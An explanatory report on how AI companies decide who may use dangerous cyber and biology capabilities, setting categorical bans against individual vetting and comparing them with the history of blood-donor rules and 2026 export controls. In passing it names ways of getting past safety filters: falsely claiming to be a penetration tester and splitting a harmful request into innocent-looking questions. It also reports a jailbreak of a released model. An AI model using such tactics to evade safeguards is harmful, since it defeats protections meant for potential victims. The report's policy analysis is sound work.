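# Individual risk assessment versus categorical restrictions for access to dangerous AI capabilities

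## What is the difference between a categorical restriction and an individual assessment?

Some AI systems can find a flaw in a company's software and write the code that exploits it, and some can help a scientist work with dangerous pathogens. The companies that run these systems must decide who may use such abilities, either by category or person by person. A categorical restriction refuses access to everyone in a class, or refuses every request on a subject, without looking at the individual case. An individual risk assessment is a decision about one applicant, based on that applicant's identity, conduct, purpose and safeguards. In 2026 the large AI companies use both, often in the same product. Blood services have faced much the same choice about donors for decades, and many countries have replaced a ban on one group with individual questions.

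A bank may pay a penetration tester to break into its own network and report the holes. The tester and a thief who wants to rob the bank may both ask an AI model to find a weakness in a login page, write an exploit for it (code that takes advantage of the weakness) and get from the first machine to the others. Their requests can match word for word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

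Abilities like these are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Plenty of work in either field doesn't raise this problem. Debugging a program, installing a patch or answering a patient's question about a lab result gives an attacker almost no help. The capabilities at issue here are closer to expert level: finding and exploiting serious software flaws, and doing advanced work on pathogens.

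*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that even a good filter cannot decide from the request alone whether to allow it. Its example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A filter can search the rest of the conversation for clues, but the user supplies those clues, and a thief can type "I am a penetration tester". Some harmful requests therefore get through, while some legitimate people get a false refusal, which is the blocking of a legitimate user or a legitimate request. Attackers can also get harmful requests through on purpose, by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of questions that each look innocent.

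*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a paper on training models so that dual-use knowledge sits in separable parts, describes an all-or-nothing choice for a company that cannot tell its users apart. The company can release a capability to everyone and accept the misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits.

### Three kinds of category

AI companies use categories to sort requests by subject, users by the group they belong to, and customers by type.

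Restrictions by subject mostly work through classifiers, automated filters that label requests or answers as risky and can block them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it set the biology classifier to catch almost every biology question and pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists but judged the possible harm from misuse to be worse. It narrowed the filter in August 2026, though professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

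A subject category can also have grades. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes. Prohibited use covers things like ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and penetration testing, low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes ordinary maintenance such as fixing a known flaw. A request for an exploit falls into the high-risk class whether it comes from a penetration tester or a thief. Anthropic said it expected to block that class for Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors." It thus describes the categorical restriction as a stopgap until it can assess individual users.

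Restrictions by group depend on who the user is, whatever the request. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announces that the company will refuse service to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates and whatever it wants the model for. Anthropic argues that the law in such places can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer. If that is right, interviewing the employees would not help much, because the danger does not depend on their intentions, and this is the best kind of reason for a group restriction. The case is weaker where the danger depends on what each member does and membership of the group is only a rough sign of it.

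A restriction can also depend on the type of customer. OpenAI sells a cybersecurity suite called Daybreak, and only businesses and other enterprises can apply for its higher level of access, Daybreak Red. Some individuals may have access as an exception, but they cannot apply for it. A freelance tester with twenty years of experience is therefore ruled out before anyone considers that experience. A plausible reason is that an organisation can promise safeguards that an individual can hardly offer, such as background checks on staff and company control of every device.

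Each kind of category leads to different mistakes. A restriction by subject blocks the tester as well as the thief. A restriction by group blocks a tester whose company has owners in an excluded group, but lets through a thief whose company doesn't. If only organisations may apply, the thief has a reason to register a company or steal the login of someone who works at one.

### The steps of an individual assessment

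An individual assessment usually happens inside a trusted access program, in which a company gives vetted users AI capabilities that it blocks for ordinary accounts. Many programs have several access tiers, each with its own entry requirements and permitted uses. The principle behind OpenAI's program is that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

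If the tester applies, the company first verifies the tester's identity. This is part of a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a banking practice that establishes who a customer is and whether the company is permitted to serve them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed extending the practice to firms that rent out computing power for AI. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

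A passport shows who somebody is but not what they plan to do, so the tester next states a purpose. OpenAI may ask which defensive work the applicant wants to support, and Anthropic asks what the team does and how it will use Claude. These answers are self-reported, and a thief can copy a convincing answer.

Applicants are supposed to close that gap with evidence. Anthropic prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually is not enough. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations must show, among other things, a business registration at least one year old, presumably to deter people from setting up a company just to get access. The applicant's safeguards matter too, because a thief could take over an honest tester's account, and checking the tester's character would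 not reveal that risk. Even the lowest tier requires an organisation to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication, which means logging in with more than a password.

OpenAI then decides by weighing identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor concerns how much good the access would do, not how dangerous the applicant is, so two equally harmless people can get different decisions. The decision can also grant partial access. An applicant to one of Anthropic's upper tiers who qualifies for a lower one receives the lower one while the review continues.

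Approval starts a period of monitoring. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), a proposal to adapt banks' rules against money laundering, describes how this could work in biology. If a researcher who has declared work on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins, the system flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the declared purpose, and the work continues. If the researcher had instead declared a study of mitochondrial genomes, the mismatch would lead to a closer review. The stated purpose is weak evidence at the time of application, but reviewers can later check the user's conduct against it. Anthropic keeps the data of everyone in its cyber program by default for a similar reason.

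The last step is withdrawing access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Feldman and colleagues would require a human review before any suspension, and they want the companies that host biological tools to share lists of people who have lost access, since otherwise an expelled user can switch to another company. They also point out that identity checks and monitoring depend on each other, because a company that only checks identities misses gradual misuse by verified users, and one that only monitors may not know who is responsible for the misuse it sees.

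The company doesn't have to do all of this itself. Feldman and colleagues propose that a university or laboratory vouch for its own researchers, arguing that an employer knows them better than a software company does.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Any way of screening applicants makes mistakes, and four terms help describe them. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a screen catches. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it lets through. The base rate is the share of dangerous people among all who apply. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all screening and testing.

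In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 990 are testers and 10 are thieves, so the base rate of thieves is 1 percent. A screen with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity catches nine of the ten thieves but also wrongly refuses 99 of the 990 testers. Only one in twelve of the 108 people it turns away is a thief. This happens because testers far outnumber thieves, not because the screen is especially bad. If there were only one thief among the 1,000 applicants, the same screen would refuse about a hundred testers and catch at most one thief.

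The tenth thief, who got in, represents the residual risk. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges this risk, stating that the program's measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and are meant to work alongside OpenAI's other safeguards.

Categorical restrictions can also be described by their sensitivity and specificity. A complete ban on the capability has, on paper, perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, because it refuses all ten thieves and all 990 testers. Open access has zero sensitivity and perfect specificity. A ban on a group could fall anywhere between, depending on how closely membership is correlated with danger. If thieves are no more common inside the group than outside it, refusing the group works no better than refusing the same number of people at random.

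In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton gives a user's account of a false refusal. Anthropic's coding tool blocked a request as a violation of the usage policy and offered a form for the Cyber Verification Program. Helton registered and was approved for dual-use work a few days later. This is one person's experience, and a mild case, but it shows the two approaches working in sequence, with a categorical filter that stops everyone and an individual assessment that then lets some people past it.

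### Mixed schemes

That sequence is common. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as moving away from restricting what its models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The description is fair but incomplete, because the restrictions on subject became the default from which verified people get an exemption. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the same arrangement, in which the company's generally available models block most cyber work and approved security professionals get looser filters.

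The exemption has limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data in every tier, however well it has vetted the user's identity, qualifications and record. Approval for cybersecurity work also does not loosen the biology filters. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) likewise prohibits some conduct for all users but does not rule out any industry or line of business as such.

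Proposals for biology draw similar lines. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends that models refuse one class of content to everyone except researchers who are checking that developers have removed it from the training data. It would open a second class to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and a third to anyone. Feldman and colleagues would first apply a fixed rule that denies access to people on government sanctions lists or with convictions under biological weapons laws, then leave other cases to the institution's discretion. Such a list combines the two approaches, because a company applies it mechanically but somebody once made a decision about each name on it.

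According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, how much of each approach to use should depend on how dangerous the capability is. The report recommends promoting wide access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to medium-risk ones with know-your-customer (KYC) checks and similar controls, and denying access to the most dangerous ones by default, except for a select few defenders. The exception is there because attackers may obtain similar tools elsewhere, and a total refusal would then leave only the defenders without them.

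Both approaches require someone to control access. The maker of an open-weight model cannot control who uses it, because anyone can download its files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AlphaProteo, a biological tool that Google DeepMind restricts to selected researchers, with ConoDL, which is open-weight. It also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards, so the rest had no process for assessing applicants or refusing requests.

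### Why blood donation is a useful comparison

Blood services have faced this choice for much longer than AI companies. A donor with an infection such as HIV can pass it to a patient. Laboratories test donated blood, but every test has a window period just after infection when it cannot detect the infection, so the services also screen donors. Turning a donor away, temporarily or permanently, is called a deferral. The older rules deferred men who have sex with men (MSM) as a group. Blood services in many countries now ask donors about their individual conduct instead.

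Screening blood donors is fairly similar to screening people for AI access. In both cases, the people at risk, such as the patient who needs the blood or the hospital whose network goes down, have no part in the decision. Most applicants are harmless, so false refusals add up, as the example above suggests. Much of what the screener knows also comes from the applicant's own answers.

Blood donation has a long record that AI lacks. Countries changed their donor rules at different times and in different ways, and they tested the blood before and after. Anthropic, by contrast, had offered trusted access for about six months when it expanded its cyber program in October 2026. The main limit of the comparison is that infected donors seldom intend harm, while people who misuse AI to break into a network or spread a disease do, and they will lie to get access.

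## How did blood donation move from group bans to individual questions?

In 1983 doctors in the United States knew that donated blood could transmit AIDS, but nobody had yet identified the virus that caused it, so no laboratory could test for it. Blood centres could only reduce the risk by limiting who donated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the American blood supply, first asked people at risk not to donate. It then barred men who have sex with men for life, shortened the ban to twelve months and later to three, and in 2023 replaced it with questions about conduct that every donor answers. The United Kingdom had made the same change in 2021 and Canada in 2022.

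### The lifetime ban

The policy of March 1983 relied on donors' cooperation. Blood centres explained the risk factors for AIDS and asked anyone with a risk factor not to give blood. According to the FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023), early measures of this kind reduced the risk significantly, though thousands of patients still caught HIV from blood or clotting products before a test existed.

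The FDA's guidance dates the lifetime ban to September 1985, six months after blood centres began testing donations for HIV antibodies, though news reports such as one in The Advocate (2007) date it to 1983. The lack of a test therefore explains the voluntary appeal of 1983 but not the ban. *Revised Public Health Service Definition of Persons Who Should Refrain*, the notice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announcing the ban, called the new tests highly sensitive and specific. Officials were worried about the donors whom the voluntary appeal had missed. Interviews with the few infected donors showed that most had a risk factor, most often sex with another man. The FDA wanted to reach men who had done this only occasionally, did not think of themselves as homosexual or bisexual, and saw no reason not to donate. It reworded the rule to cover any man who had had sex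 with another man, even once, since 1977, the year it took as the start of the American epidemic.

The early tests could also miss recent infections, because they detected antibodies, which the body takes time to make. Excluding the group with the most infections gave patients some protection against donations made during this window period. In 1992 the FDA restated the ban in a memorandum that also excluded people who had sold sex or injected drugs, and it kept the ban on MSM until 2015.

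### The dispute over the ban

By the 2000s American laboratories were also using nucleic acid tests, which detect HIV's genetic material and cut the window period to about nine days. By 2006 the Red Cross and two other organisations responsible for the safety of donated blood were calling the ban "medically and scientifically unwarranted", but the FDA kept it.

In the late 2000s, the FDA defended its ban on MSM donors on a question-and-answer page. HIV was 60 times as common among MSM as in the general population. Even excluding men who knew they were infected, and so were unlikely to donate, it was 200 times as common among MSM as among first-time donors. With more than 20 million transfusions a year, even a one-in-a-million failure could matter, and staff occasionally released blood by mistake before the test result was in, or even after a positive one. The FDA acknowledged that the ban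 turned away many healthy men, but it gave priority to patients' safety. It also said that no questions about monogamy or safe sex had reliably identified MSM whose risk was close to that of other donors.

Research that the government started after 2010 found that computerised stock control had made mistaken releases of blood a very small source of risk, according to the FDA's *Revised Recommendations for Reducing the Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* (2015). HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men also overstated the risk from those who would donate. Among male donors who said they had had sex with men, 0.25 percent had HIV, compared with 11 to 12 percent of men who regularly have sex with men. Men who suspect they are infected seem mostly not to donate. However, these donors had all ignored the ban, so they may not resemble the men who would donate if the rules allowed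 it.

Opponents also complained that a man who had been faithful to one man for twenty years could not donate, while a man with many female partners could. The FDA replied that men who have sex with men had a higher risk of HIV on average, which was correct. In a study of American blood donors, a history of sex between men was associated with a 62-fold increase in the risk of HIV, and several partners of the opposite sex in the past year with a 2.3-fold increase. But a blood service can learn very little about a faithful man from an average over all men who have sex with men. The main disagreement was over whether any screening question could identify such low-risk men.

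Meanwhile, fewer men were obeying the ban. The estimated share of male donors who had had sex with men rose from 0.6 percent in 1993 to 1.2 percent in 1998 and 2.6 percent in 2013. Many MSM regarded the ban as discriminatory, though the FDA denied that it was, and some knowingly donated anyway. A group ban that relies on self-reporting protects patients only if donors answer truthfully, and by 2015 the FDA considered this one to be growing less effective.

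### Twelve months, then three

In 2010, a government advisory committee called the ban "suboptimal" but wanted to keep it until research supported a safe alternative. After the research was finished, the FDA reviewed the options.

The FDA could have dropped its questions about HIV risk and relied on laboratory tests. But the United States had about 50,000 new infections a year, and the tests could miss an infection for the first nine days, so the FDA calculated that this might quadruple HIV transmissions through blood. Testing donors twice, 10 to 14 days apart, would have required two visits for each of millions of donations. Some people favoured a five-year deferral, which would leave time to react if a new infection spread quickly among men who have sex with men. The FDA did not find the evidence for choosing this over a one-year deferral compelling, although data on past infections could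 hardly settle whether the longer deferral was needed to guard against an unknown one.

The FDA also considered individual assessment and rejected it. Nobody had validated a questionnaire for the purpose. Donors who honestly said they were monogamous could still be wrong about their partners. The FDA estimated that infidelity occurred in about a quarter of supposedly monogamous couples, both heterosexual and male same-sex. Condoms failed in 1 to 2 percent of acts of anal sex.

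That left a deferral of one year, which Australia had already tried. Its blood service found 24 HIV-positive donations in both the five years before the change and the five years after it, even though it collected more blood in the second period. The comparison was not perfect, because Australian donors, unlike American ones, sign a declaration and can face fines or prison for lying. An advisory committee still voted 16 to 2 for one year, and in December 2015 the FDA recommended that blood centres defer a man for 12 months after his last sexual contact with another man.

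The new rule still applied to the whole group. The New York HIV organisation GMHC objected in *FDA's Ban on MSM Blood Donations* that the rule did little for most MSM, because they are not celibate. The FDA answered that it had no robust data on any deferral shorter than a year. GMHC also complained that the rule covered transgender women who have sex with men but not transgender men who do, because the FDA went by gender assigned at birth. In fact, the FDA's 2015 guidance recommended using donors' self-reported gender. Either way, a rule about men has to define who counts as a man, which is unnecessary when everyone gets the same questions.

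Political pressure grew after the mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016. Within days, 116 members of Congress wrote to the head of the FDA, and in July the agency asked the public for evidence on alternatives (Mezher, 2016, *FDA to Reevaluate Gay Blood Donor Guidance*).

In April 2020 the FDA cut the deferral to three months. By then it had monitored the 12-month rule for two years and seen no increase in risk. The United Kingdom and Canada had moved to three months without reporting problems, and all American blood centres were using nucleic acid tests, which detect HIV and hepatitis B and C within three months of infection. The timing had more to do with blood shortages caused by COVID-19, and the FDA told blood centres they could apply the rule immediately. It also replaced the indefinite exclusion of people who had sold sex or injected drugs with a three-month deferral.

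A three-month wait is much longer than the nine-day window period. The FDA had explained in 2015 that donors misremember dates and do not always follow the rules, so a wait that barely covered the window would fail too often.

### The British and Canadian questions

In 2019, the British government commissioned a review from the For the Assessment of Individualised Risk (FAIR) steering group. The group studied infection data and ran surveys and focus groups with donors, staff, patients and men who have sex with men. *Can donor selection policy move from a population-based donor selection policy* (2020) linked a higher risk of infection to new or multiple partners, a recent bacterial sexually transmitted infection, and chemsex (using stimulant drugs to enhance sex). People who reported one of these were more likely to report another, so a blood service could learn a good deal by first asking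 about new or multiple partners in the past three months.

Donors who said yes would then be asked about anal sex, and those who said yes again would have to wait to donate. FAIR also recommended asking about chemsex in the past three months and about treatment for gonorrhoea or syphilis in the past year.

The group considered letting people with new partners donate if they always used condoms, but decided against it because answers about condoms were less reliable than answers about other conduct, and donation sessions offered too little privacy for detailed questions. The service would also have lost many donors it already accepted if it had asked everyone with a new partner about condoms, whatever kind of sex they had. The result is a known false refusal, since men with a new partner have to wait even if they are careful. FAIR called its proposal a first step towards a truly individualised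 policy and suggested that electronic forms might later allow finer questions.

The change took effect on 14 June 2021, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2021), the record of the British Parliament. FAIR's second report led the government to drop a question about whether a donor's partner had had sex in parts of the world where HIV is very common, as NHS Blood and Transplant announced in *Steering group concludes that donors no longer need to be asked* (2021).

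Britain still restricts other categories of donor, and JPAC's *Injectable Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) for HIV prevention* (2025), a notice from the committee that writes the British donor guidelines, lists them in full. Anyone who has ever injected drugs without a prescription can never donate. Anyone whose partner has ever taken money or drugs for sex must wait three months after sexual contact with that partner. JPAC explains that such partners may be at higher risk "at a population level", the same reasoning behind the old rule on MSM. The United States was slower to drop that rule, but it asks people who have injected drugs to wait only three months.

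Canada shortened its ban in more steps, from a lifetime to five years in 2013, one year in 2016 and three months in 2019 (Health Canada, 2022). In April 2022 Health Canada, the national regulator, authorised Canadian Blood Services, which collects blood everywhere in the country except Quebec, to ask all donors about their sexual behaviour instead. The new questions started in September.

Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for Change in Blood Donor Deferral Criteria* gives the reasons for the change. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the window period, which is now eight days. Canadian Blood Services used a model to estimate that the HIV risk would rise from 1 in 25.9 million donations to 1 in 20.7 million. That is a 25% increase, or about one more case in every 100 million donations. Health Canada expected this slight increase and accepted it, because it did not consider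 it meaningful. A panel of outside experts unanimously supported the change. Health Canada attached conditions, including a monitoring plan and an assessment after five years.

Canadian Blood Services tried a narrower question, about receptive anal sex, but found that donors did not understand the term well and answered inconsistently. It therefore asks about anal sex in general. As with asking about condoms in Britain, the more precise question would have turned away fewer safe donors if people had answered it reliably.

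| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month deferral for MSM | April 2020 | 2017 (Northern Ireland 2020) | 2019 |
| Individual questions | May 2023 | June 2021 | September 2022 |
| Wait after a pill to prevent HIV | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Wait after an injection to prevent HIV | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Wait after taking money or drugs for sex | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |

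### The American questions of 2023

The FDA published draft guidance in January 2023 and the final version in May. Eight years earlier, it had rejected individual assessment because there was no validated questionnaire. By 2023, Britain and Canada, which had patterns of HIV infection similar to those in the US, were assessing donors individually and had reported no safety concerns, though Britain had less than two years of experience and Canada only eight months. The FDA had also funded ADVANCE, a pilot study of risk factors among MSM who were interested in donating.

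One objection from 2015, that donors cannot report risks they do not know about, still applies. For example, a donor with a single long-standing partner passes even if that partner is secretly unfaithful. The FDA still expects no loss of safety, mainly because of the British and Canadian experience, its own monitoring and the quality of the tests.

An American donor first reads material about the risk factors for HIV and can then leave without explaining why. The questionnaire, which covers the past three months, asks whether the donor has had sex with a new partner and whether the donor has had more than one partner. Going back to a former partner counts as having a new one, and a doctor at the blood centre decides in unclear cases. Only donors who answer yes to either question are asked about anal sex, as America's Blood Centers (2023) explains. Those who answer yes again are deferred for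 three months. Using condoms makes no difference, because they "are not always effective and can break or slip," according to AABB (2023), an association for transfusion medicine.

Suppose three people with no other risk factors come to donate. One man has been married to another man for ten years. A second man has had only oral sex, with two different men. A woman met her boyfriend two months ago and has had anal sex with him. Under the 2020 rule, a blood centre would have turned away both men and accepted the woman, provided that her boyfriend had not recently had sex with a man. Under the 2023 rule, it accepts both men and defers the woman.

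This is a limited kind of individual assessment, because nobody looks at the donor's circumstances as a whole. The questionnaire applies a fixed rule to a few answers so that a busy blood centre can use it on everyone.

Several fixed deferrals also remain for all donors. Anyone who has ever tested positive for HIV is permanently excluded. Donors must wait three months after exchanging sex for money or drugs, injecting non-prescription drugs, or having sex with someone who has done either in the past three months or has ever tested positive for HIV. The same wait applies after a transfusion, a needle-stick injury, treatment for syphilis or gonorrhoea, or a tattoo, unless a state-regulated shop applied the tattoo with sterile needles and fresh ink.

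### Drugs that can hide an infection

The most disputed deferral concerns HIV drugs, which interfere with the tests in two ways.

Antiretroviral therapy can lower the amount of HIV in a person's blood until tests no longer detect it, and people with undetectable levels do not transmit the virus through sex. They could still transmit it through a transfusion, because the drugs do not clear the virus from the body and the recipient gets a large volume of blood directly into a vein. Some people on treatment have nevertheless donated. The FDA therefore excludes anyone who has ever taken medication to treat HIV.

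People who do not have HIV take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to avoid infection. It works well, but if a user does become infected, the drug may delay when a test can detect the infection, so the test can come back negative although the blood is infectious. The same applies to post-exposure prophylaxis, which people take after a possible exposure. The FDA defers users for three months after the last pill and two years after the last injection, because injected drugs stay in the body much longer. JPAC notes that traces of the injected drug cabotegravir can remain for many months after the injections stop.

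Dorfman (2023), in *Lift the Blood Ban, But Don’t Penalize PrEP Users*, objected that this deferral greatly reduces the number of MSM who can donate and penalises people for protecting themselves. The California state senator Scott Wiener similarly complained in KERO's *New blood donor policy opens doors, raises questions for PrEP users* that people on PrEP cannot donate despite having almost no risk of HIV, but may be able to if they give it up and take more risk.

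Wiener is right about the odds of infection, but the FDA is worried about the rare PrEP user who does become infected, because the test is most likely to miss that donor. It also tells donors not to stop their medication in order to give blood. Dorfman's point about numbers is weaker than it looks, at least in Britain, where JPAC expects that the questions about partners would rule out most PrEP users anyway. The deferral still excludes some safe donors, such as a man who takes PrEP but has had only one partner for years. Better questions about his conduct would not help him much, because the test could still miss an infection. Canadian Blood Services is working with outside experts on HIV testing to find out how far it can shorten the wait.

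### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States was still using the 2023 questions in January 2026, when *From Policy to Practice* (Wachter, 2026) described them. The FDA announced in May 2023 that every donor would be asked the same questions "regardless of sex or gender", but it has since changed some wording, and a later copy of the guidance has only "regardless of sex". The FDA has also drafted guidance that would extend the approach to donors of human cells and tissues.

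The main American addition came in July 2025, when AABB put lenacapavir, a new PrEP drug injected twice a year, on its list of medications with a two-year deferral. In the same month JPAC issued the British two-year rule for injected PrEP, which had previously had the same three-month deferral as pills.

Australia, whose data had helped persuade the FDA to adopt the 12-month rule, kept a group rule longer than the United States did. Its blood service was due to start asking all donors the same questions about sexual activity on 20 April 2026 (Haemophilia Foundation Australia, *Changes to blood and platelet donation rules*). Iceland's gender-neutral rules took effect on 1 September (Lavers, 2026, *Iceland implements gender-neutral blood donor rules*).

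Russia, by contrast, will exclude people with certain psychiatric diagnoses from donating blood, whatever their sexual conduct. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia to ban transgender people from donating blood* (2026), the health ministry has approved a list of conditions that rule out donation from 1 January 2027. The list includes a class of psychiatric diagnoses that covers "transsexualism" in the older international classification that Russia still uses. It also includes disorders "related to sexual development and orientation", a diagnosis that the support group Vykhod says Russian doctors sometimes give to gay and bisexual people.

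## What happens when AI access is restricted by category?

The old blood bans relied on donors to admit they belonged to the banned group. An AI company that excludes a country or its citizens has the same problem, and its users often have more to gain by lying. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with Chinese majority owners, but some of them kept using its models. In June 2026 the US government barred most foreigners from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for Americans too.

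### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms already excluded China and some other countries, but that rule depended on where a customer was. A Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and sign up as a Singaporean customer. Anthropic found that companies were doing this and adopted its 50 percent ownership rule to stop it. The rule counts indirect ownership, so a Chinese parent can't avoid it by putting a holding company between itself and the subsidiary. A firm with a 45 percent Chinese shareholder is harder to classify, because the general wording covers any ownership structure that puts a firm under control from an excluded country. Somebody has to judge whether the 45 percent stake gives the shareholder that control.

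Besides the legal pressure on Chinese companies, Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting their access to Claude. It said the companies could build services that end up helping the Chinese military and intelligence agencies. They could also use Claude to improve their own AI and compete with American companies, partly through distillation (training one model on another's answers). The concern about competition has little to do with dangerous capabilities, and it applies just as much to a firm that wants help with accounting software.

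An executive estimated that the rule cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The rule's effect on China is less certain, because Anthropic describes itself as the only leading AI company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled subsidiaries abroad. If that is right, the subsidiary in Singapore can buy from a competitor.

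### The directive of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. It offered the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their own software first. This program, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American companies and soon added about 40 more, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*. The government then approved Anthropic's list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later added about 50 others, and officials reportedly resented this.

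One of the additions was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. The White House suspected it of ties to China and asked Anthropic to revoke its access, which Anthropic did at once. The evidence against the carrier itself looks thin. It had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, though its parent, SK Group, has large interests there. SK Telecom denies any such ties. Whether or not the suspicion was justified, the government had been able to remove a single customer with a request.

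On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

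The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, called a "deemed export". Anthropic's own foreign employees therefore also lost access.

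The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By ten that evening, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. This was the safe choice because there were criminal penalties for giving access to a foreign national, but none for cutting off Americans.

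Checking passports would not have solved the problem, even with more time, because the regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents of the United States, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out. A Canadian engineer who is a lawful U.S. resident could therefore use Fable 5, while one in Toronto with the same passport could not.

Many users also never log in to Anthropic. If a bank builds Fable 5 into a tool for its staff, Anthropic receives requests from the bank's account without knowing which employee typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns them to trace every such connection, including automated agents and contractors' access. The bank would have to sort its own staff by nationality and residence before Anthropic could safely serve it.

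### The exemption and the withdrawal

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted some organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His second letter listed them in an annex and also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies.

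Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. The government had in effect replaced a nationality test with an employer test, so a Canadian working for a listed company could now use Mythos 5, but an American whose employer was not on the list could not.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners.

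In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The dispute over who could use Fable 5 ended with a tighter filter for every user. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. The law firm had a side in the dispute because it sued over the directive.

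### The approved customers of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI avoided a directive by agreeing to a limited release. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, it launched its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a small group of customers at the government's request. OpenAI did not publicly name the roughly 20 customers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). It submitted their names to the government, which gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

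OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to powerful models, but agencies had not yet written it. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, a company had good reason to agree to such a request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to the process becoming "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them.

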